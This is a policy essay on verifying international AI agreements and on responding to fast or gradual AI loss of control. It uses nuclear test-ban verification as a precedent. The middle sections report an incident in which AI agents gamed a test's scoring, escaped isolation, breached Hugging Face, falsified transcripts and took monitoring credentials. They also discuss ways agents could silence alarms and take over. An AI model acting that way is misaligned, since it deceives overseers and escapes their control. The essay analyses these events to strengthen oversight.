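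The group then ran three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

| Trial | Scale | What the group tested | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Exchanging the short messages | Equipment and standards needed more work |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, with a fourth centre in Canberra | Exchanging full recordings as well | One data centre would work better than four, and the software was inadequate |
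| January 1995 to 2000 | 43 main and 90 auxiliary stations by the end, with 60 countries taking part and one centre in Arlington | Running the whole system every day | The treaty organisation could take over the software |

The second trial took four years to arrange. It produced 42 consecutive days of data, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was later called.

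Politics held the group back for much of its first decade. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and for years Soviet experts did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador suddenly proposed a much wider exchange of full recordings. The group could respond because it already had a design, the results of one trial and members who knew each other. It finished a more ambitious design in March 1989.

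Seismologists also studied how a government might cheat. One way would be to set off a bomb just after an earthquake, so that the earthquake's signal hid the explosion's. In September 1979 a Norwegian station happened to record a Soviet explosion of less than one kiloton about a minute after a large earthquake in Kamchatka. Only the earthquake stood out in the usual frequency range, but the explosion was plain at higher frequencies.

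Other research helped to prevent false accusations. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974, because the tests produced such strong seismic signals. But the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much more energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. NORSAR's scientists measured a different type of seismic wave and got more reliable estimates of the size of explosions, including the Soviet one in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

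### What was ready when the talks began

Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests started in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had stopped testing. The group had already completed two trials, and in March it showed the negotiators its plan for the third. The single data centre began regular operation only in January 1995, a year into the talks. Negotiators therefore had a tested design and experienced people from the beginning, but not a finished system.

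They used much of this work. Most of the treaty's 50 main seismic stations had taken part in the third trial, and the new treaty organisation could directly adopt the design of the data centre. The United States later donated the software.

The treaty also relies on detecting radioactive material, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. No international group had spent years testing these methods together, so experts had to build a shared understanding of them during the talks. They still agreed on all three networks. Early joint research was therefore not essential for getting a technology into the treaty. However, negotiators left out satellites because they were too expensive, and left out sensors for the flash and electromagnetic pulse of an explosion partly because few countries knew enough about them.

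Even the seismic network caused a late political dispute. In January 1996 Russia objected that the planned stations would monitor its test site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American one in Nevada, and it wanted stations at all the nuclear powers' test sites. The negotiators settled on a new group of seismometers about 250 km from the Nevada site and a better station in Kazakhstan, near the Chinese border. Governments could bargain over specific changes because the experts could estimate what each station would detect.

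The negotiators also had to decide who would judge a suspicious event. The treaty's data centre analyses signals and sends the results to member states, which decide for themselves whether a country has tested a bomb. Ringdal and colleagues point out that poorer countries may lack the experts to form their own view. An on-site inspection needs 30 votes in a council of 51 states.

### A treaty that is not in force

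The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty in September 1996, but it can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them had not ratified it by 2021, and the number rose to nine in November 2023, when Russia revoked its ratification from 2000. *Frequently asked questions*, by the CTBTO, which is preparing for the treaty, lists the United States and China among the countries that have signed without ratifying. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* counts 178 ratifications worldwide, but any one of the 44 countries can still block the treaty.

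The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, even though twenty years of research had made cheating much harder. Some opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and senators could still ask for more certainty than any monitoring network could provide.

The research still produced a working network. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and governments gave the organisation a budget of almost $130 million in 2021. By then, 303 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were certified. But nobody can order on-site inspections, the most intrusive part of the system, until the treaty enters into force.

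### What governments would have to check for AI

Suppose the United States and China agree to test every new frontier model for its ability to help build weapons of mass destruction, and to release it widely only if it passes. A government could cheat by submitting a weaker model for the test, secretly training a second model in a data centre the other side knows about, or using chips the other side doesn't know about.

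*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides the problem into checking declared computing and detecting undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors need to know that the declared models really came from the declared work and have the properties the agreement requires. For undeclared computing, they need to know that known data centres have no large amount of unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a collection of scattered chips large enough to matter.

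AI chips are harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear tests. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground explosion, but AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance, so checking them usually requires access to buildings, equipment or people inside the country. Seismologists could also practise on earthquakes every day, and nothing similar exists for AI.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. Their work had not gone through formal peer review. The last column of the table is a judgement based on their descriptions.

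| Layer | How it works | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran, for confidential analysis | Not against a determined state, though some chips have basic versions |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips and look for anything undeclared | No, the devices and the analysis need more work |
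| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work to see whether it explains the total | No, a government might fake the work or the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected, private channel | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes, with uncertain results |
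| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes, but other countries may not be able to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. How well they would do so depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three layers usable now (whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering) has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. But whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the people who know about the violation are few and loyal, and intelligence agencies often depend on such people too. The combined chance could then be little better than 50 per cent. The technical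 layers would add evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty.

### What inspectors could do without new technology

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit data centres and count the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. Each country would declare where its AI chips are and keep a register of them. Inspectors would check a random sample, then install cameras and control the exits so nobody could remove chips between visits.

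A fairly small sample can be effective. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that they notice at least one missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only 100 chips are missing, the chance of detection falls to about 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at finding large diversions, which matter most for an agreement on large-scale AI. It cannot detect chips that a country never declared.

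Undeclared chips are the bigger problem. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types. Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A register requires no new invention, but every year without one adds more chips that inspectors would later have to trace.

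Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing. Inspectors could address part of this by limiting the connections between chips. Many chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve a finished model efficiently but could not easily join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the equipment but not see any code. This setup would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

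A more ambitious method is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows that its declared work leaves too little spare capacity for a violation. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 per cent of that time. That leaves about 4.4 million chip-hours a year unexplained. If a forbidden training run takes 20 million chip-hours, the operator would need more than four and a half years to do it in secret.

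Five such centres working together could finish in about 11 months. Using all their chips openly, they would take about 17 days, so the inspections would slow them down by a factor of 20. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming for a factor of more than 100, because they assume a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. To reach that in this example, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip-hours, and for every data centre that might take part. They would need the new technology to confirm that much without seeing a company's secrets.

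### How long the new tools would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long some of this technology would take to build. One design puts a secure processor next to an existing AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm where the chip is, and more advanced versions could compare its activity with what its owner has declared. They expected the location version to take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

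Building better security into new chips would take at least two years, partly because rival governments would have to be sure that nobody had added a hidden weakness. Replacing most of the chips in use would then take more than a year. Scher and Thiergart also want early work on data centres that both sides trust and on chips that can run finished models but not train new ones.

These are rough estimates that two researchers made two years ago. The time still needed has fallen only if someone has done the work since then, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still described many verification technologies as unbuilt or untested.

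Suppose a crisis makes governments willing to negotiate, and sealed enclosures take 24 to 36 months in all to get ready. The table shows when the enclosures would be ready, depending on when work begins and when governments become willing.

| Plan | Opening in 12 months | Opening in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and produce them, starting today | 12–24 months after the opening | 0–12 months before the opening |
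| Develop them today, but wait for the opening to produce them | 12–24 months after | 12 months after |
| Start everything at the opening | 24–36 months after | 24–36 months after |

Governments could pay for verification research now and postpone the much larger cost of fitting devices to millions of chips. If an opening for a treaty comes in 12 months, committing to production in advance would not help, because development would take at least that long. If the opening comes later, waiting to produce the devices delays them by up to two years, but starting the research early still saves one to two years.

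Whether a year matters depends on how long governments stay interested. The test ban talks took more than two and a half years. In talks of that length, enclosures that took 12 to 24 months from the opening would be ready in time, but those that took 24 to 36 months might not be. Frightened governments might also sign an agreement within months, as they did after Chernobyl. That agreement would have to begin with inspections and interviews and add devices later.

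### Who pays

The Group of Scientific Experts could run its trials because governments had already spent heavily on seismology. By 1970 the United States had put about $450 million into research on detecting underground explosions, part of which paid for 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. The prototype data centre in Arlington had about 50 full-time staff and cost around $30 million a year. Other countries paid for their own stations, and some helped poorer countries take part.

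Baker and colleagues list funding for AI verification research as an open problem alongside the technical ones. They suggest that the money could come from AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the American defence research agency, which paid for much of the seismic work when it was called ARPA. The safety institutes probably could not fund the research from their present budgets, since the American institute's budget of $15 million a year is half of what the Arlington centre cost in the 1990s.

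A single government could fund most of the early research, but it would be unwise to do it all alone, because a rival will suspect any device its opponent designed. The joint trials gave Soviet scientists a data centre in Moscow and a say in every report, so they knew first-hand how the methods worked. American and Chinese researchers could start with something similarly unthreatening, such as trying to defeat a sealed enclosure around an ordinary computer.

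### Whether AI will outrun the methods

Early research may prepare for the wrong technology. This was less of a risk for seismologists, because seismic waves behaved the same way even as computing changed rapidly. Their system kept doing the same basic job as it went from telex messages in the 1970s to 3.1 megabytes of data a day in 1991 and about 36 gigabytes a day now, according to Console.

AI developers keep changing what inspectors would measure. If better methods halve the computing needed for the forbidden training run in the earlier example, the five data centres could finish it in under six months instead of 11. Developers are also learning to train a single model across distant sites, so inspectors may have to watch smaller data centres. A model can also gain dangerous abilities after its main training, or from the computing it uses while answering questions. A rule about the size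 of training runs would then miss much of the danger.

Researchers have good reason to be selective about which verification methods they study, because a method built around one training technique could be obsolete before a treaty exists. Knowing where AI chips are would probably remain useful for longer, since training and running large models both require many of them. But that knowledge could also become less useful if a highly capable AI system helped a government make chips in secret.

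Even with better devices, inspectors might confirm that a model used less computing than the agreed limit, or scored below a certain mark on a test, without anyone knowing whether this made it safe. Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would achieve what governments want. Work on verification needs to go together with work on testing models, or governments may choose rules because they are easy to check.

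### Surveillance and trade secrets

A device that can show a foreign inspector what a chip is doing can also show the chip owner's own government. If such devices can also switch chips off, whoever controls them has power over every company that depends on those chips. Better lie detection would help inspectors in interviews, but it would also help secret police. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power.

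Under the proposed safeguards, inspectors would monitor only very large collections of chips, which would leave most researchers and small businesses alone. Devices would release a conclusion without revealing the underlying code or data. Several parties would have to approve any use of a mechanism that could enforce the rules as well as check them.

These safeguards would be easier to keep inside a treaty than outside one, because a government could adopt published research for its own purposes and ignore them. The risk depends heavily on the method. Counting chips gives a government little new power over its citizens, while a remote switch in every chip could give it a great deal. It would be sensible to start with methods that only observe, and to require a stronger justification for those that can also intervene.

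### An excuse for delay

Governments that don't want a limit can say they are waiting for a way to verify it, and research may help them by making inaction look like preparation. The Group of Scientific Experts met for years while the nuclear powers kept testing, and it had no authority to set a date by which its methods would be good enough.

But for most of that time there was no treaty to delay, and governments could have used a lack of research as an excuse just as easily. The partial ban of 1963 suggests a better approach. Governments banned the tests they could detect and left the others for later. This reduced radioactive fallout, although they took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered underground tests.

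Governments could treat AI similarly, starting with a register of chips and inspections of the largest data centres, neither of which requires a new device. They could also ask researchers to say in advance what evidence would be enough to verify each further limit, such as accounting for 99 per cent of the chip-hours at declared sites. A government that later called a limit unverifiable would have to say which part of the standard the methods had failed to meet.

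## Can any international mechanism act fast enough in a fast takeover?

Inspections and chip registers work over years, but a fast takeover could finish within hours. If it took weeks or months, governments would have time to consult each other, but only if someone noticed it early enough.

### The timing condition

Counting from the moment an AI system starts to act outside human control, an international response can succeed only if:

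time to detect + time to attribute + time to notify + time to decide + time to act < time until nobody can reverse the situation

Detection ends when someone with authority understands that a system is out of control. Better monitoring and overnight staff can shorten detection, but a system that hides its activity can lengthen it. Attribution here means identifying the system and whoever runs it, and ruling out an attack by another state. Attribution is faster if technical experts already know whom to contact to compare evidence.

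Preparation can probably save the most time on notification and decisions. A call on the defence line between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice, while a text message to a duty officer takes minutes. Governments can also decide beforehand how they will respond to certain situations. Actions such as disconnecting data centres and replacing stolen passwords are faster if people have rehearsed them and have the legal power to carry them out. But they take longer the further the system has spread, so a delay in any earlier step slows them too.

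Safeguards can also push back the deadline for stopping a takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on three factors outside the model: where people use it, what opportunities it has to affect the world and what it has permission to do. An AI agent that can't spend money or reach other computers would need longer to gain irreversible power. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, which would make it harder for copies to spread. But nobody would know the exact deadline during a takeover, so governments would want to leave a wide margin.

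### How long the steps took in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives the best measurements so far of how long some of these steps take. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were mainly trying to find out how to fool its automatic scoring, not to take over anything. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event | Days from 8 July |
|---|---|---|
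| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | −43 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents in a cybersecurity test, but they let the test continue | −11 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline | −3 |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests reach the public internet | 0 |
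| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 8 |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 11 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source, and tells Hugging Face | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 13 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 17 |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models | 21 |

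Hugging Face dealt with the attack a week before OpenAI knew about it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools helped the company finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Staff first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

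Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents they were to shut them out, so the steps in the condition can overlap. Attribution took longer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, a separate incident from the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked about some stolen credentials that its investigators had found, and Hugging Face recognised two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI computer in its own investigation, though it is unclear when. The two companies might have found the link sooner if their technical staff had compared evidence on 17 July.

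OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to the agents but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. After the more serious discovery on 5 July, OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests within two days. OpenAI writes that the leaders of its incident response did not understand at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

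The independent investigation shows how hard it can be to establish what happened, even with the developer's help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, but still had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they called "often-unreliable". Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response.

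### Takeovers lasting hours, weeks and a year

The next table applies the timing condition to three levels of preparation. Most of the first column comes from the Hugging Face case, counted from 8 July. The column also includes two days' notice for a call on the defence line and an invented week for a joint decision. All the numbers in the other two columns are invented.

| Step | No preparation | Contacts and procedures ready | Steps authorised in advance |
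|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 11 days | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Attribute | 1 day | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Notify | 2 days | 1 hour | No added time, since it happens during the action |
| Decide | 7 days | 24 hours | 30 minutes |
| Act | 5 days | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| **Total** | **26 days** | **About 3 days** | **6.5 hours** |
| In time for a 10-hour takeover? | No | No | Yes |
| In time for a three-week takeover? | No | Yes | Yes |
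| In time for a one-year takeover? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the 10-hour takeover, even well-prepared governments would need more than 20 hours to reach a joint decision, so only steps authorised in advance are fast enough. Each government would take those steps in its own territory and tell the other what it was doing. The response could still fail if the AI system had copies in a third country with no such arrangement.

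Ordinary preparation makes the most difference in the three-week case. Unprepared governments finish five days too late, while governments with working contacts and procedures have almost 18 days to spare.

A year is at or beyond the slow end of a fast takeover. Unprepared governments would need 15 days for the four steps after detection, so they would succeed if they noticed the takeover by day 350. That appears to be plenty of time, although a system that had a year would also have more opportunity to hide. With contacts and procedures ready, governments could notice the takeover as late as day 362. Preparing those four steps therefore gains less than two weeks, whereas better detection could gain months.

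### What officials could not decide

Officials have not had to make these decisions in a real takeover, but some have practised. In the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025, groups of 11 to 14 people played members of a US National Security Council committee. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation from the players.

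In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had affected driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal their goals.

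The players struggled most with attribution, because different culprits called for conflicting responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

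The players also did not know which machines to switch off first, or whether the government could switch them off at all. They had no plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed. Players in one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that governments would use to coordinate.

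All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before such a crisis. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. A government could authorise steps like these before it knows the cause.

These results have limitations. The organisers asked players what capabilities they wanted, so the long list isn't surprising. There was no Chinese team, so nobody tested whether Beijing would answer the back channel or believe what it heard. The scenario also gave players the correct attribution after a week. In the real incident, OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents, which were not trying to hide from human investigators.

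Another exercise, IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. A real government could also face evidence of a runaway system that looks like evidence of sabotage.

### Triggers and authority agreed in advance

Governments can save time by deciding beforehand who may act, under what conditions and for how long. For example, two governments could agree to let a duty officer in each country disconnect certain data centres for 12 hours if a developer reports that a dangerous model's weights have escaped. The order would then lapse unless a minister extended it.

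*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) could help in writing such rules. It distinguishes accidental losses of control, which call for measures similar to circuit breakers, from adversarial ones, in which a system deliberately undermines human control and the response has to escalate. It also proposes three classes of response, matched to an incident's severity. However, it does not cover detection and verification, so officials would first have to work out which kind of incident they faced. Officials in the Robot Insurgency exercise could not do this in the first half.

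A trigger can also fail because it describes the wrong event. If it requires escaped weights, it won't apply to a model that stays on its developer's computers and takes control of the company from inside. A broader trigger would cover this case, but it would leave more to the duty officer's judgement and take longer to apply.

Delegating authority also carries a danger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses how a government that hands over power to deal with a crisis may lose control of the domain it was trying to protect. This danger is greatest if officials conclude that people are too slow and let an AI system decide on shutdowns. Strict time limits and a list of permitted steps would help, as long as someone outside the chain of command can enforce them.

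Washington and Beijing have not publicly agreed on any such triggers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said future talks could cover protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### Automatic alerts and false alarms

Monitoring software could alert several governments at once, with technical details of the suspicious activity, before any official had reviewed the alert. This would cut notification time almost to zero, but nearly all the alerts might be false.

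Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 large data centres each have an alarm that goes off falsely one day in a thousand. They would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If a real loss of control happens once in ten years and the alarms detect it 95 per cent of the time, about one alarm in 385 would be real. A system that shut down a data centre at every alarm would do so needlessly about every ten days.

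Requiring a second, independent alarm to go off on the same day at the same data centre would reduce false alarms to about one in 27 years. About 71 per cent of double alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch about 90 per cent of real cases. But the two alarms might not be independent, because one faulty software update could set off both. An AI agent could also silence both. Axios reported that when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems in July, they obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool.

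The harm a false alarm does depends on which responses are automatic. An unnecessary message wastes a few hours of an expert's time, but an unnecessary shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the data centre, and a criminal or a hostile state might trigger one on purpose. During a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing might read a sudden disconnection of American networks as preparation for war. It would therefore be safer to automate only the messages and perhaps some brief, easily reversed restrictions, and to let people decide on larger shutdowns. In the fastest takeovers, however, waiting for that decision could make the response too late.

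### National action first

A government can usually stop machines in its own territory faster than it can consult another government. It could stop them immediately and notify others at the same time, much as Hugging Face shut out the attackers before anyone knew whose agents they were. It would still be useful for governments to agree beforehand on what each will do at home and what it will tell the others.

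The main danger is that a government may act outside its own borders. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise considered options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Using such a weapon on a data centre in another country would be an attack on that country, even if the target was a runaway AI. An agreement could allow governments to act without consultation only within their own territory. This would protect other countries from unilateral attacks but leave copies of the AI running in any country that did nothing.

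A government that acts alone can cause problems even at home. If it wipes infected computers, it may destroy evidence that another government needs to find the remaining copies. It may also wait too long because it is reluctant to damage a leading national company.

### Using the months of warning

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after an internal team first noticed similar behaviour. If a takeover gives comparable warning, governments could take some steps before the final hours, such as putting technical staff on duty, testing their contacts and checking that the people who would order a shutdown have the legal power to do so.

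Recognising a warning would require records of smaller incidents. METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

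Most of these incidents did not lead to anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and the important warnings are much easier to identify in hindsight. If governments stopped work after every minor incident, the costs would add up and companies would have a reason to record fewer incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own report, since criticism could make AI companies less willing to invite outside investigators again.

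### Whether speed makes international bodies useless

Sceptics can cite the July incident as evidence that international bodies are too slow, since there would have been no useful information to share over a hotline until a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents. If future agents work faster, the response will depend even more on the people who run the affected computers and on the laws of the country they are in.

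Supporters reply that international bodies do most of their work before a takeover starts. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, describes a slower route to a takeover. Agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the company's security. They then recruit newer, more capable models, and the company gradually hands them more of its work. By the time the agents control the company, governments and armed forces may depend on its systems. Before then, governments could agree on how companies should monitor their agents, share incident reports and practise shutdowns.

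Cotra wrote in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months. She also said the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. These are personal judgements, and there is no agreed scale for how close an incident comes to a takeover. Her account doesn't entirely support early international work either, because she warns that future agents could cover their tracks better and that another warning this clear may not come.

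The sceptics seem right about hotlines in a takeover that lasts hours, but their argument doesn't apply to drills and monitoring rules already in place when it begins. Those depend on governments changing what AI companies do in ordinary times. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announced the US–China incident channel without a starting date. The channel doesn't require governments to change what AI companies do, so by itself it would add little to either country's readiness for a takeover.

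### What the pace of AI progress can tell us

AI agents are improving so quickly that response times measured in 2026 may soon be a poor guide. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the size of the software tasks they can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, it will grow 11- to 64-fold in the two years governments might take to build a joint procedure.

The trend doesn't show how long a takeover would take. An agent that can do a larger task isn't necessarily faster, and an AI system trying to seize power might have to wait for people to build chips, power stations or robots. The trend also doesn't show that AI systems will seek power. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, although they were willing to break into another company's computers to do so.

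The July incident showed that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other can organise an attack within days, and that a leading developer can fail to notice. AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from their tests, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But defenders also have AI, and it helped Hugging Face complete its analysis within hours. Nobody knows whether AI will shorten response times faster than it shortens the time available to respond. Governments could at least measure how fast they respond by timing each step in regular drills, including one that starts on a Saturday night.

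## What use are crisis bodies if control is lost gradually and no crisis comes?

Fast alerts and practised shutdowns help only if an event triggers them. People could also lose control of their institutions over ten or twenty years in which AI systems mostly work as intended and no event triggers an alert.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of this danger, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives even people without a vote some influence, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

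In the economy, a firm that uses AI to cut its costs puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. In culture, ideas have so far needed human minds to spread, which somewhat limits how much they can harm the people who hold them. That limit weakens if AI systems write most of what people read and act as companions to many of them. A state that taxes AI companies and automates its offices and police depends less on its citizens' consent. Oil states are a partial comparison, since many of their governments have felt little need to share power with people they don't tax.

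These changes can reinforce each other. Voters might ask the government to protect their wages, but by then AI may shape both the news they see and the advice ministers receive. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of influence could become permanent, and that the decline could look like prosperity for a long time.

The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an economic scenario that shows how control could be lost gradually, without a crisis. Output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income drops from around 60 per cent towards zero once AI has automated about 80 per cent of tasks. A government that watched only economic growth would think things were going extremely well.

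Some accounts of gradual loss of control end in a crisis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A crisis body might be useful at that point, although the governments it served would already have lost much of their ability to act. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that may involve no such event.

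### Why no step is an incident

Suppose a tax office lets an AI system decide more and more appeals. Karson and Koh's definition of an AI incident, from their proposal for a US–China channel, has four parts, and the tax office meets none of them:

- There must be a discrete event, but the office extends the system's role a little every month.
- The AI must malfunction, behave unexpectedly or fall into the wrong hands, but this system does what the office bought it to do.
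- The event must endanger life or property, but taxpayers simply get faster answers.
- It must require an urgent, large-scale response, but nothing about the system is more urgent this week than last week.

Karson and Koh exclude slow-onset problems because these need "sustained mitigation rather than emergency response". Their examples are technical, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, so they may not have been thinking of social change. Their wording still excludes it, which is reasonable for an emergency channel.

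Reporting laws have the same gap. California's, for example, mostly covers deaths, injuries and damage. Gomez and colleagues found that chronic harm can continuously meet the criteria for an international response. A gradual loss of influence may never meet them. In either case, officials learn nothing new by checking the criteria each year.

A hypothetical ministry has 1,000 officials who can decide cases without AI. AI effectively decides 5 per cent of its cases at first, and that share rises by 9 percentage points a year. The number of officials who can work without AI falls by a fifth each year as people retire or get out of practice. The ministry must file a report if, in any year, AI's share rises by more than 10 points or the number of these officials falls by more than a quarter. It would need 400 such officials to take the work back from AI. The numbers are invented.

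| Year | Cases AI effectively decides | Officials who can work without AI | Report required? | Could the ministry take the work back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 32% | 512 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 50% | 328 | No | No |
| 8 | 77% | 168 | No | No |
| 10 | 95% | 107 | No | No |

The ministry loses the ability to change its mind in the fifth year, when AI decides only half its cases, yet it files no report all decade. A stricter limit of 8 points a year would produce a report every year, which officials would soon treat as routine. A better rule would require a report when AI's total share of cases first passes 25 per cent, which would happen in the third year, early enough to train more staff. A report at 50 per cent would come too late.

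All these rules assume that somebody can measure how many cases AI effectively decides. But an official who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still appears in the records as the person who decided.

### What could carry over

Common measurements are probably the most useful thing crisis preparation could contribute. A ministry could slip deliberately wrong recommendations into its officials' work and count how many they catch. Airports test screeners similarly, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. The AI institutes' joint tests showed that small differences in method can change a score, so governments would have to agree on how to run such a test before comparing results.

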